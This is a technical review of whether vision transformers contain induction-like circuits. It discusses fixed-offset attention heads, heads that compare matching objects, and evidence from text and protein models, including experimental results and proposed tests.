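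- That head's output moves the prediction toward the content of the patch it attends to.
- Changing the neighbor record changes where the later head attends.

For the second condition, let $q$ be the masked position and $s$ the position of its match. A reasonable score is the average attention from $q$ to $s$ over many images with randomly placed motifs, minus the same average after unrelated patches replace the first motif:

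$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[A_{q \to s}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\text{control}}_{q \to s}\right]$$

The subtraction removes attention that depends only on position.

Measuring this at masked patches is important. In repeated text, an induction head attends from a token to the *successor* of its earlier copy, while a head that compares tokens directly attends to the copy itself. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) scores the two patterns separately. In the image example, however, both kinds of head would link one D to the other. If both copies are visible, a head can link them because they look alike, without any neighbor record. Researchers have found heads that link similar objects in images, but these are not necessarily induction heads.

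The copying condition also needs a different test. Olsson and colleagues tested whether a head raises the logit of the attended token, but an image model has no fixed vocabulary of patches to score. Work on protein language models, whose tokens are the 20 amino acids that make up proteins, suggests a substitute. In *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) gave the protein model ESM2 two copies of a sequence and masked one amino acid in the first copy. The model predicted the masked amino acid with near certainty. When they also masked the aligned position in the second copy, the prediction became uncertain again, but masking a different position in that copy did not have this effect. When they replaced the aligned amino acid with one that fitted the protein badly, the prediction changed to match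 it.

All three manipulations are easy to repeat with patches. In natural proteins, but not in random sequences, the swap was less effective for the two rarest amino acids, so learned expectations still had some influence. An image test should therefore include artificial motifs that no training photograph contains.

To test the last condition, researchers could use activation patching to replace the record "C on the left" at the question mark with a record of another patch, X. If the heads are linked, the later head's attention should shift toward a place with X on its left. Researchers would need to let that head recompute its attention, because the frozen-pattern ablations that Olsson and colleagues used would hide this effect.

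Catruna and Radoi ran a close equivalent. They masked the middle of "X ? Y" and supplied two conflicting sources. One matched on the left and supported answer A, and the other matched on the right and supported answer B. The model gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the left-neighbor head shifted the prediction toward B, and removing the right-neighbor head shifted it toward A.

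### Other ways to fill in the patch

A model could predict the hidden D correctly without any of this. It might continue the colors and edges around the gap, or use what it knows about the class. For example, a model trained on many images of dogs can fill in a second eye without attending to the first.

MAE models may fill in masked patches using something between general knowledge and copying. According to *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025), they group patches by visual pattern and build a summary of each group. A model could then reconstruct a masked brick patch from the summary of the brick group, rather than copying any single patch.

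In a regular pattern, a head can find the right content by always attending a fixed distance away, without comparing any patches. If tiles repeat every four patches, for example, it can attend four patches to the left.

Two changes to the example distinguish between these explanations, provided the first motif is far enough from the second to lie outside the gap's surroundings.

| How the model fills the gap | Replace the first D with a new patch E | Move the first motif elsewhere |
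|---|---|---|
| Match-and-copy | Prediction changes to E | Prediction stays D |
| Smooth filling-in | Little change | Little change |
| Class knowledge | Little change | Little change |
| Summary of similar patches | Partial shift at most | Little change |
| Fixed jump | Prediction changes to E | Copies whatever is now at the old distance |

Only match-and-copy should follow the content in the first test and the motif in the second. A summary could produce the same results if the group contained just one patch, so the image should also include patches that resemble D but have different neighbors.

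Training can favor the fixed jump. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, trained a one-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger token appears twice and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. The model's input already included each token's predecessor, so one layer was enough for induction. In every training sequence, the same number $\ell$ of irrelevant tokens came before each trigger, so the position of the second trigger determined the position of the answer. With $\ell = 3$, for example, the second trigger is always at position 9 and the answer at position 5.

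Training strengthened both strategies at once. Positional links for different values of $\ell$ are separate from each other, while every sequence strengthens the same content-matching rule. The balance therefore depends on how much the strongest positional link contributes to the total:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with spacing $\ell$. If $\ell$ is always 3, $R$ is 1. If $\ell$ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, $R$ falls to about 0.27. Kawata and colleagues proved that the model learns induction when $R$ is below a threshold and fails on some irregularly spaced sequences when $R$ is above a second one. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but with a less sharp transition.

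Tile sizes and camera distances vary between photographs, which should likewise make any single jump distance less useful. But the proof uses absolute positions and doesn't settle what happens with relative encodings, so image models with rotary encodings could learn different shortcuts. Good performance on a single brick wall doesn't show whether a model is jumping a fixed distance or matching content.

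Behavioral tests also can't show that attention heads do the copying. Kantroo and colleagues found that CARP, a protein model that uses convolutions instead of attention, became almost certain about repeated sequences too, as long as the repeating unit was shorter than about 70 amino acids.

### The "composition circuit" hypothesis

There is an informal hypothesis that vision transformers contain "composition circuits" that work like induction circuits. First, a "modular" attention head attends to patches in several directions around the current patch. Then a "composition" head in a later layer moves the relevant features of those patches to the current patch. One patch near a grasshopper's head might contribute a green diagonal and another a sideways curve. With these features in one token, a feed-forward network could recognize the combination as part of a grasshopper.

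The motivation is sensible, because a vision transformer begins with simple features of separate patches and must combine information across them to represent whole objects. The supporting evidence consists of attention maps from a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches. On a picture of a car, early layers show strong bands of attention around the current patch, and attention spreads much more widely from about layer 8 or 9. This pattern fits a move from local to global processing, but many other mechanisms would also produce it. A 224-pixel image is also only a 7 by 7 grid of these patches, so even a 3 by 3 neighborhood covers almost a fifth of it.

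Nobody has yet identified a composition head or tested the proposal with ablations. It's also unclear why the second head is necessary, because a head that attends to a neighbor can already bring that neighbor's features to the current patch.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, it describes a different operation from induction. The modular head resembles the heads that would write the neighbor record, but the composition circuit then combines the neighbors to identify what is at the current position. An induction circuit would use them to find a similar position elsewhere in the image and copy from it. The grasshopper example doesn't require this search, since it works with only one grasshopper in the image. A model could therefore have composition circuits throughout and still fail the two-motif test.

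### Whether left-to-right prediction is necessary

Most evidence for induction heads comes from models that predict the next token and can only attend backward. If the circuit depended on this setup, there would be little reason to expect it in an ordinary vision transformer.

Catruna and Radoi compared masked and left-to-right models with the same architecture and training text. Their two-layer masked models copied about equally well from earlier and later text, with average gains in log probability of 4.13 and 4.07. In both kinds of model, induction appeared abruptly and needed at least two layers. The masked models did worse than the left-to-right ones when the only visible tokens near the gap were to its left (2.23 against 3.46), but better when tokens on both sides were visible (4.39). Masked training is therefore enough to produce induction in small text models, and its advantage comes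 from the added context to the right of the gap.

The best evidence from larger models is about proteins. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million). Both models attend in both directions and learn by predicting hidden amino acids. Each test sequence contained a segment that occurred twice, and the model had to fill in one hidden amino acid in one copy.

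| Kind of repeat | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: identical segments among random amino acids | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Identical segments in natural proteins | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Approximate repeats in natural proteins | 79.0% | 79.7% |

The synthetic segments were 10 to 30 amino acids long, with 0 to 50 random amino acids between them. Aligned positions were therefore 10 to 80 steps apart, so no single offset would work for every example. In the approximate repeats, up to half of the amino acids differed between copies. The hidden amino acid was the same in both copies but was next to one that had changed.

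To find the components responsible, the researchers compared each sequence with a corrupted version. They left the copy with the gap unchanged and replaced every amino acid in the other copy with its most likely evolutionary substitute. They then used attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the prediction would change if one component took its value from the corrupted run. This takes much less compute than patching every component separately, but is approximate.

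The researchers then intervened directly, keeping the highest-ranked attention heads and feed-forward layers and overwriting all the others with their values from the corrupted run. They calculated the circuit's faithfulness, which is the activation-patching score based on the average log probability of the correct amino acid, and accepted a circuit once it recovered 85% of the full model's performance on this scale. In ESM-3, this took about 14% of the components for identical repeats and 17% for approximate ones. The circuit for approximate repeats also handled identical repeats, but the circuit for identical repeats didn't fully handle approximate ones.

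The researchers selected 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 attention heads, which appeared consistently across repeated searches, and clustered them by their behavior. The result was three groups:

- 99 heads attended mostly at fixed offsets, before or after the current position.
- 43 heads favored particular amino acids.
- 7 heads were induction heads, which attended between aligned positions in the two copies and promoted the amino acid they attended to.

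ESM-C had the same three types, with 62, 28 and 12 heads. In both models, the induction heads were the first group to raise the probability of the correct answer, which they did in the middle layers. Fixed-offset heads occurred throughout the network and had little direct effect on the output. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that these heads and the early feed-forward layers build a description of each position's context, which the induction heads then match.

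This comes close to the circuit in the two-dimensional example. The evidence is weakest for the link between the heads, which the researchers estimated from gradients. Fixed-offset heads seem to influence induction heads partly through the feed-forward layers. The researchers did not remove an offset head and check whether the induction heads lost their match. They also analyzed the circuit only on sequences that the models handled well, so the analysis describes successful copying and may miss what happens in harder cases.

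The results on approximate repeats are encouraging for images. Many early neurons responded to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution, which would help the model treat slightly different contexts as equivalent. An image model might do the same with features such as "fur" or "brick". But ESM-3's accuracy was only 45% on repeats of at most 10 amino acids with 25–50% of them changed, compared with 96% on repeats longer than 25. A 2 by 2 motif is also very short, so a model that fails on small motifs might still match larger regions.

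ESM-3's accuracy fell further, to 42.9%, when the hidden amino acid was next to a gap, where one copy had extra or missing amino acids. This is plausibly because an insertion shifts the neighbors, so a record of what is one step to the left no longer matches between the copies. The second copy of an object in a photograph is often larger, rotated or seen from another angle, and each of these changes would similarly disrupt a record based on fixed offsets.

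The protein results make it hard to argue that an induction circuit needs left-to-right prediction. They are weaker evidence about whether image training produces one, because proteins are one-dimensional, have a vocabulary of 20 and often contain long repeats, and protein models are trained directly to predict hidden tokens. Among the main image models, MAE, DINOv2 and DINOv3 have the training objectives closest to this, so they are the more promising ones to search.

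## Heads that attend to a fixed neighbouring patch

The first step of an image induction circuit needs heads that play the same role for patches as the previous-token head does for words. The most likely candidates are the "Offset Local Attention Heads" that Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) found in every vision transformer they examined in *Teaching Matters*. These heads attend to a patch at a set direction and distance from the current one, usually right next to it.

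### How re-centered attention maps reveal them

Fixed-offset heads are easy to miss in ordinary attention maps. If a head always attends one patch to the left, its target moves with the query patch, so an average over all query patches looks almost flat. Walmer and colleagues avoided this by shifting every map so that the current patch was at the center, and only then averaging. For an offset $\delta$, such as one column to the left, this gives

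$$\bar{A}(\delta) = \underset{\text{images},\ p}{\text{average}}\; A_{p \to p+\delta}$$

where $p$ runs over the patches and $A_{p \to p+\delta}$ is the attention from patch $p$ to the patch at that offset. A constant offset shows up as a bright spot away from the center. Attention to particular objects mostly blurs out, because an object lies in a different direction from each patch. The researchers used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of 50 categories. With 196 patches per photograph, each head's average covers 980,000 maps.

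The averages showed four kinds of local head:

- Strict local heads attend almost entirely to the current patch.
- Soft local heads attend to a wider area around it.
- Axial local heads attend to an area stretched along the row, the column or both.
- Offset local heads attend to a spot or small region displaced vertically or horizontally from the current patch.

The average attention distance that Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured can't separate a soft head from an offset one.

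The main comparison covered six training methods: supervised classification, CLIP, DINO, MAE, MoCo and BEiT. MoCo trains a network to recognize two altered views of the same image among views of other images, and BEiT predicts discrete codes for masked patches. Walmer and colleagues extended the analysis to 20 models, from Small to Huge, with patches 8 to 32 pixels wide. Each model had many offset heads, with different offsets, and some of the larger models also had diagonal ones. These heads typically occurred only in the first three to six layers, except in MAE and BEiT, which also had them in deeper layers.

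These averages don't show whether a head attends to the left neighbour in every image or just more often than to other patches. Content alone could produce a vertical offset. For example, a head that attends from objects to sky would attend upward on average, because sky is usually at the top of a photograph. But it's hard to see how content alone would concentrate attention exactly one patch away, or produce a horizontal offset, since photographs have no comparable difference between left and right.

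*How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) plots heads in two dimensions by the similarity of their attention patterns. Many lower-layer heads form tight clusters because their patterns barely change between images, while higher-layer heads are scattered. This is some evidence for fixed patterns in early layers, but not specifically for attention to a neighbouring patch, because the result also covers heads that attend mainly to the current patch.

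### Whether vision transformers need them

Walmer and colleagues argue that offset heads are "absolutely necessary". A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each neighbor, so it can test directly whether one feature lies to the left of another. Attention has no built-in equivalent. Suppose that a soft local head gives weight $w_0$ to the current patch and $w_1$ to each of its four neighbors. Before the output matrix, its result is

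$$w_0\, v_{\text{here}} + w_1 \left(v_{\text{left}} + v_{\text{right}} + v_{\text{above}} + v_{\text{below}}\right)$$

Swapping the left and right neighbours leaves this sum unchanged, so the head can detect that a beak is next to an eye, but not which side the beak is on. An offset head that reads only the left neighbour can distinguish the two arrangements.

The model may not need this kind of head. The argument only requires some head to treat directions differently, and a head that covers everything above the current patch would also do that. Absolute position embeddings may also let the model represent how patches are arranged, because they put each patch's location into the vectors that a head copies. Adding these vectors together isn't enough, because for contents $a$ and $b$ and position vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the sum $(a+e_1)+(b+e_2)$ equals $(b+e_1)+(a+e_2)$, so it doesn't show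 which content was where. But if an earlier feed-forward layer has combined "beak" and "column 5" into a single feature, even a head that treats all directions alike can pass on the arrangement.

All 20 models have offset heads, but this doesn't show that models need them. Training could produce them in every model simply because they are useful and easy to learn.

Vision transformers can apparently classify ImageNet images without heads that attend to a fixed neighbouring patch. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) trained Base-size models that reached 82.7% accuracy with fixed sine and cosine position embeddings, 82.8% with learned ones, and 81.2% with none. The model without position embeddings treats an image as an unordered collection of patches, so none of its heads can select a neighbour by position. *SAF3R* (2026) reports a consistent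 result from a study of four transformers that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs. One of them, MapAnything, has no positional encoding before its attention operation and showed no positional heads.

Much of the useful spatial arrangement may be inside the patches. Nguyen and colleagues also moved nearly all the pixels to new places before cutting the image into patches, using the same shuffle for every image. This reduced accuracy by 25.2 points. They suspect that the shuffle not only separates neighboring pixels but also makes it harder for the same weights to work on every patch.

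A model trained with position embeddings can come to depend on them. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, shuffled a trained supervised model's position embeddings among the patches, and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 28.5%. Each patch still had a distinct position vector, but a head that had learned to attend one patch to the left would now attend to a patch elsewhere in the image. Reliance on these offset heads would explain the drop, as would reliance on any other computation that uses the grid layout.

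### Building direction into a model

Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, come close to testing the symmetry argument directly. They used ConvMixer, a convolutional network that combines information across space and across channels in separate steps. They fixed the spatial filters and trained the rest of the network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With 3 by 3 filters, accuracy was 90.7% when each filter used a single random offset and 81.7% when every filter took a symmetric average. Training the filters as well gave 91.8%.

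Their explanation is that later layers can combine the nine single-offset filters into any 3 by 3 filter, but can't recover directions from copies of the same average. This supports Walmer and colleagues' reasoning, although a uniform average is cruder than the soft heads in a trained transformer, which also operate alongside other heads.

Zheng and colleagues also set the starting weights of a Tiny vision transformer so that each head attended to approximately one fixed neighbor, though training could then change the heads freely. Compared with a standard random start, this added about 2 to 4 points on three small datasets, but less than 1 point on ImageNet. One plausible reason is that ImageNet has more than a million images, enough for the model to learn suitable heads by itself.

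Walmer and colleagues suggested that building direction into attention might improve vision transformers. Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this in *LookHere*, using a model with no position embeddings. In each layer, they restricted eight of the 12 heads to a field of view pointing in one of eight directions, and made attention weaker with distance.

The LookHere paper tried eight training configurations for each method to compare LookHere fairly with seven other position encodings. LookHere improved classification by an average of 1.6% at the training resolution. When trained on 224-pixel images and tested on 1,024-pixel ones, it beat rotary embeddings by 21.7%. The directional masks were crucial, but many arrangements of directions worked. The fields of view were 45 to 180 degrees wide, so the experiment supports directional heads in general, not specifically heads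 that read one adjacent patch.

### Ablations and rotary models

None of these experiments removes offset heads from an ordinary trained model, and Walmer and colleagues did not ablate them either. Their collection contains no models with rotary embeddings. In the closest test, Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in individual heads of four rotary models, including DINOv3. This removes a head's access to position but leaves its other weights intact.

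Researchers measured how closely the similarity between patch vectors followed distance on the grid, after shuffling the image content so that only position could produce this relationship. In each model, they found the head number whose removal from every layer did the most damage. Switching off the rotations for that head number eliminated between 31% and 88% of the positional structure after four layers, with the largest effect in DINOv3. A small number of heads can therefore produce much of the positional structure in the early layers.

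The effect on classification was usually small. In the three models with a classifier, Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations of one selected head number in the last six layers, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The same change lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points with all rotations in the first six layers already off. The later heads matter more when the early layers have not supplied position, much like the backup heads in language models.

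Most of the heads that restored position mainly affected either rows or columns. The top two in each model also attended to nearer patches, on average, than the heads that contributed most to the early structure. Both findings are consistent with heads that attend at a fixed vertical or horizontal offset. But Mannes and colleagues could not determine what these heads compute, and each "head" in the experiment was a group of six heads with the same number in different layers. Re-centered maps of the individual heads would be a useful next step.

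### Corner, edge and modulus heads

An informal inspection of a vision transformer with a 7 by 7 grid found three other geometric patterns in the first layer: a "corner head", an "edges head" and a "modulus head". The evidence is attention maps, without ablations, and how to classify the heads depends partly on what their names mean.

If the corner head attends to the corners of the image, it depends on absolute position. The top-left corner is three rows up and three columns to the left from the center of the grid, but six rows up and six columns to the left from the bottom-right patch, so no single offset describes both. The same is true of a head that attends to the image's edges. Re-centering would spread either pattern across a wide area, so it could hide these heads while revealing offset heads.

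The modulus head is more ambiguous. If the patches are numbered from 0 to 48, row by row, all the numbers in a column have the same remainder when divided by 7. A head that attends to patches a multiple of 7 away from the current one therefore attends along the current column. This depends on relative offset, and the head would look axial in a re-centered map. A head that attends to the same column from every patch would also produce a regular pattern of remainders, but it would depend on absolute position. Comparing the modulus head's maps for query patches in different columns would distinguish the two.

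Heads that attend by relative position can also reveal a patch's absolute position at the image border. A patch in the leftmost column has no left neighbor, so a head that normally attends left must attend elsewhere. This may help explain a result that Mannes and colleagues found in the rotary models, whose rotations encode only offsets. After four layers, linear probes identified a patch's row or column with 95–100% accuracy on the corresponding border, but with only 14–56% accuracy in the middle.

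### Comparison with previous-token heads

In a language model's attention table, a previous-token head produces a line just below the main diagonal, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses this line to identify such a head. If image patches are numbered row by row, a head that attends to the left neighbor produces almost the same line, with a gap at the start of each row. In a 14-column grid, a head that attends to the patch above produces a line 14 places below the diagonal. Heads that attend to the patch on the right or the patch below produce lines above the diagonal, where GPT-type models allow no attention.

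| | Previous-token head | Fixed-offset image head |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Backward | Up, down, left or right; diagonal in some larger models |
| Offsets that cover the adjacent context | One | Four, or eight with diagonals |
| What it writes | A copy of the preceding token's content | Not established |
| Later head that reads it | Induction head | None identified |

An image model may not need a separate head for every offset. If one head copies from the left and a head in the next layer copies from above, a patch can receive information from its upper-left neighbour. The earlier two-motif example needed only the left and upper neighbours.

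A more serious gap in the comparison concerns what the heads output. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) reports that a previous-token head writes its copy in a remapped form. In the Redwood team's models, described alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, the head copied information into a new subspace, and the induction head's query-key matrix mapped it back to the usual token embedding. The separate subspace keeps "A came before this token" distinct from "this token is A".

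Image heads would also need to keep content from different directions distinct. If the left and upper heads wrote their copies in the same form, a patch with C on the left and B above would have the same record as one with B on the left and C above. Re-centered maps don't show what a head writes, so they can't be used to test whether heads make this distinction. An offset head might write the negative of its neighbor's content, which would help later layers detect a change between the two patches.

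Walmer and colleagues propose that fixed-offset heads could be used to check how two features are arranged. This doesn't require a later attention head either, since a feed-forward layer could recognize the combination within one residual stream. The closest evidence of a link from fixed-offset heads to induction heads still comes from the protein models of Pomerants and colleagues.

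## Heads that compare matching objects within one image

The second step of an image induction circuit needs a head that links one part of the image to a similar part elsewhere. The closest known candidates are heads that connect two objects so the model can determine whether they are the same. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) studied them in the most detail.

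### Two same-different tasks

Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers on two tasks. In the discrimination task, each image shows two small objects on a white background, and the model has to classify whether they match in both shape and color. The relational match-to-sample task uses two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, so the model has to classify each pair and then compare the results.

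The objects combine 16 shapes with 16 colors, for 256 in total. The researchers aligned them with the patch grid, so that each object fits inside one 32-pixel patch or a 2 by 2 block of smaller patches. They added noise to the colors and shifted each object slightly within its patches, which prevents a model from simply comparing pixels. Each task had 6,400 training images, half of them "same" examples.

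The researchers then ran the fine-tuned models on 500 "same" and 500 "different" images. For each head, they measured how much of the attention from an object's patches went outside that object, leaving out the class token. They took the larger of the two objects' values and averaged it over the images. A score near 0 means the head's attention stays within each object, and a score near 1 means most of it goes elsewhere.

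In CLIP ViT-B/16, most heads in the first half of the network attended within objects, and most later heads did not. Lepori and colleagues also tracked attention to the other object and to the empty background separately, using the strongest head in each layer. On the discrimination task, attention within objects peaked at layer 3 (counting from 0) and attention to the other object peaked at layer 6. On the relational task, attention to the other object peaked at layer 5, followed by a peak in attention between the two pairs. They call the within-object phase the perceptual stage and the between-object phase the relational stage. After layer 6, nearly all the attention that left an object went to the background, possibly because the model stores information in empty patches.

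With only two objects on a white background, a head can find the other object without searching for the one that matches. The scores also combine "same" and "different" images, so they don't show whether a head attends more strongly when the objects match. In the relational task, one pair is always in the top left corner, which could help the model tell the pairs apart by position. These heads may therefore just combine information about two objects, leaving a later component to check whether they match.

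### Swapping an object's shape or color

Lepori and colleagues tested what the comparison depends on by changing one property of an object inside the model. Suppose an image shows an orange cross and a brown cross. If the researchers can change only the orange cross's color to brown in the model's internal representation, the model should switch its answer from "different" to "same".

Their method, Distributed Alignment Search, learns a rotation $R$ of the residual stream and a mask $m$ of zeros and ones. Let $x$ be the vector for the object that the researchers want to change and $s$ the vector for an object in another image. The edited vector is

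$$x' = R^\top\left[(1-m)\odot Rx + m\odot Rs\right]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The edit replaces only the coordinates that the mask selects. In this example, the correct answer for the other image is also "different", so transferring that answer instead of the color could not produce "same".

In CLIP and DINOv2, these swaps worked in the early layers for both shape and color, but failed when the researchers took the vector from the wrong object in the other image. These results are good evidence that the models store shape and color in separate sets of directions and use them to make the judgment. For objects that covered four patches, the researchers shuffled the source patches while learning the swap. The swap could then succeed only if every patch carried information about the whole object, so the early layers must combine information across an object's patches.

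The interventions changed the residual stream, not individual heads, so they don't show which heads read the shape and color. In CLIP, swaps at layer 5 or later did no better than chance, which is slightly puzzling because attention between objects peaks at layer 6. If the comparison took place mainly there, changing a color at layer 5 should still affect the answer. The comparison may start earlier, since attention to the other object rises steadily through the first layers. Or the model may have mixed shape and color by layer 5, making it impossible to swap one without the other.

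The researchers also tested whether the comparison works only for familiar objects, by giving both objects the same artificial shape or color vector. In CLIP, the model often treated the objects as matching if the vector was the sum of two real ones. Averages of real vectors worked less well, and random noise did not work at all. The comparison therefore generalizes somewhat, but not to arbitrary vectors.

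In the relational task, a linear probe could tell by layer 5 of CLIP whether each pair matched. When the researchers added the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair at that layer, the model reliably treated the pair as different. As a control, they added the direction that agreed with the pair's true relation, which had little effect. The same directions worked whatever the objects looked like, so CLIP represents the result of the comparison abstractly. DINOv2 gave similar results.

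### Models without the two stages

The two stages did not appear in every model. This table compares the Base-size models that Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned with all 256 objects. Accuracy is for held-out images of the same kind.

| Pretraining | Pretraining images | Two stages | Discrimination | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | Yes | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | Yes, less cleanly | 99.5% | 98.2% |
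| Supervised classification | 14.2 million | Loosely | 97.5% | 89.3% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | No | 98.0% | 93.4% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | No | 95.6% | 87.7% |
| None | 0 | No | 80.5% | 50.1% |

DINO and MAE mixed within-object and between-object attention throughout the network. The model without pretraining had almost no heads that attended within objects and performed at chance on the relational task.

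MAE beat the supervised model on the relational task without showing clear stages. A model with the stages can still fail on new kinds of images. Lepori and colleagues tested the discrimination models on 1,024 realistic computer-generated scenes without further training. CLIP reached 93.9%, but DINOv2 scored 48.0%, about chance, even though its attention still showed the two stages.

Training experiments give better evidence that the stages help a model learn. The researchers trained models from scratch on only 32 of the 256 shape-color combinations. For some models, they added a loss term that rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5 and between objects in layers 6 and 7. This raised discrimination accuracy from 76.5% to 93.9%, and accuracy on unseen combinations from 76.0% to 92.3%. On the relational task, a version of this term that also rewarded attention between pairs left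 accuracy at chance. Adding a second term that encouraged the model to keep shape and color separate raised accuracy to 94.1%. When the researchers removed only the reward for attention between the two objects in a pair, accuracy fell back to 49.9%.

Lepori and colleagues suspect that the stages depend more on the amount of pretraining than on its objective. The contrast between DINO and DINOv2 fits this explanation, but DINOv2 also added an objective for individual patches. The researchers measured attention between objects only after fine-tuning the models on a task that requires comparison, so it's unclear how much of it the models had before.

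### Directional heads in the same model

Lepori and colleagues also examined four randomly chosen CLIP heads on a single image. One head in layer 1 attended from left to right within each object, and other heads in that layer attended in other directions. By layer 5, a head linked all four patches of each object to one another. In layer 6, another head attended from each object to the other.

This CLIP model therefore contains both directional heads and heads that link objects, which are roughly the two parts an induction circuit needs. But the researchers did not test whether the later head uses any output from the directional heads. They left the exact roles of heads and feed-forward layers to future work.

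Two of the same researchers later studied the early heads more closely in *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026). They generated images of colored blobs and moved one patch on a blob's edge in or out of line with its neighbors. They measured how much the neighboring patches attended to it, then repeated the measurement with the patch rotated to break the outline. In a range of models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, some heads attended more to the patch when the outline continued across it. Most of these heads were in the first four layers, and their scores were fairly consistent across blobs, open curves and ImageNet objects (average correlation 0.66).

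Removing the five highest-scoring heads often made a probe worse at detecting whether two patches belonged to the same object, especially when the outlines were intact. So some early heads that attend to neighbors respond to content as well as position. They would be less dependable than a previous-token head as the first step of an induction circuit, because they would record a neighbor only where an outline continues.

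In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) studied relational matching in models that combine vision and language. They gave each model four separate images, two examples and two candidates, and asked which candidate belonged with the examples. One candidate reused the examples' objects, while the other had new objects arranged in the same pattern. The early layers grouped the images by object and the late layers by pattern. Using activation patching, the researchers identified in each model one head with a dominant effect on each kind of choice. This is causal evidence about individual heads, which the 2024 experiments lack. But it concerns a language model comparing several images, so it may not apply to an image encoder comparing two objects in one picture.

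### The comparison with duplicate detection

The heads that link objects in CLIP resemble the duplicate-token heads found in language models at least as much as they resemble induction heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small, which attend from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. An induction head attends to the token after that occurrence, so the repeated-sequence test distinguishes the two.

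A duplicate-token head can signal that a token is a repeat without passing on anything about what followed it. Later heads can use this signal in opposite ways. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), the signal helps a language model choose which word to copy in a task about colored objects, but leads the model to ignore the name that appeared twice in a task about names. Induction heads contribute to the same signal, so a head's attention pattern doesn't fully determine its role.

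In Lepori and colleagues' experiments, attention heads attend from each object to its counterpart, and the model then represents whether the two match. This is close to duplicate detection, except that the heads may attend to the other object whether or not it matches. There is no evidence that they retrieve information about what lies beside the counterpart. The images were also poorly suited to finding this, because each object usually had only white background next to it.

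*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) provides a clearer case of duplicate detection. Murphy trained small vision transformers to classify images from 100 ImageNet classes, with a penalty on how much information the attention heads wrote to the residual stream. With a strong penalty, only one of the 36 heads remained active. This head, in the last layer, seemed to mark patches that belonged to a repeated pattern. The same thing happened in all three training runs.

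To check this, Murphy took 1,024 patches and pasted copies of each one at 4, 16 or 64 random places in its image. The head's output at the original patch shifted further as the number of copies grew, and its attention maps highlighted the copies. In another model, a head that had not appeared to detect repetition showed no consistent change.

This can't be an induction circuit, because no other head was active to supply a record of neighboring patches. The copies also had different neighbors from the original, so the head must have matched the patches themselves. Its output was effectively a single number, far too little to carry the content of a patch.

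The penalty discourages copying content, so ordinary models could still copy more. But copying may not help much with classification. Murphy's model reached 69.2% accuracy with no attention, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary vision transformer.

| Head | Where it attends | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token head (text) | Earlier copy of the same token | A signal that the token is a repeat |
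| Induction head (text) | Token after the earlier copy | That token's content |
| Head that links objects (Lepori and colleagues) | The other object | Not established; the model later represents "same" or "different" |
| Repetition head (Murphy) | Copies of the same patch | Roughly one number, which changes with the number of copies |

### The missing link

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have shown an image encoder in which a fixed-offset head feeds a matching head that copies content. The existing experiments were not designed to find this circuit, so it may still exist.

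In Catruna and Radoi's small text models, repeating the context raised the log probability of the correct token by 3.5 to 4.7. Removing the single head that recorded each token's left neighbor reduced this gain by 2.1 to 3.3. The induction heads placed 25–70% of their attention on the matching position, compared with about 3% for the next-highest head. Similar evidence for images could come from planting repeated motifs in pictures and removing the fixed-offset heads one at a time.

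MAE's decoder is a natural place to look for this kind of copying, since it fills in hidden patches. *Rethinking Patch Dependence for Masked Autoencoders* (2024) reports that hidden patches attend about 3.7 times as strongly to visible patches as to other hidden ones, and that this preference appears in all eight decoder layers. Copying requires this preference, but hidden patches would also attend to visible ones to continue a nearby edge or color, so it is only weak evidence that the decoder searches for a matching context.

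*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. The researchers removed each of the 128 heads in an MAE decoder in turn and measured how well the model completed interrupted outlines. Which heads mattered depended on the task and the measure, and the researchers found no dedicated group for each perceptual rule. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) traces a preference for convex shapes to particular heads in models trained by masked prediction. Neither result bears directly on induction, because a model can complete an outline without finding a second copy of it. Removing heads one at a time can also miss a circuit if other heads take over for the one removed.

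Sorting heads by their attention maps is also unlikely to reveal the circuit. *Pruning as a Lens* (Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats each DINOv2 head's attention map as a network of linked patches. It describes "convolutional" heads with smooth local patterns, "router" heads that concentrate on a few isolated patches, and heads that pick out objects or their parts. The method averages the attention from patch A to patch B with the attention from B to A, so it can't distinguish a head that attends left from one that attends right. An induction head would probably look like any other head that links similar patches.

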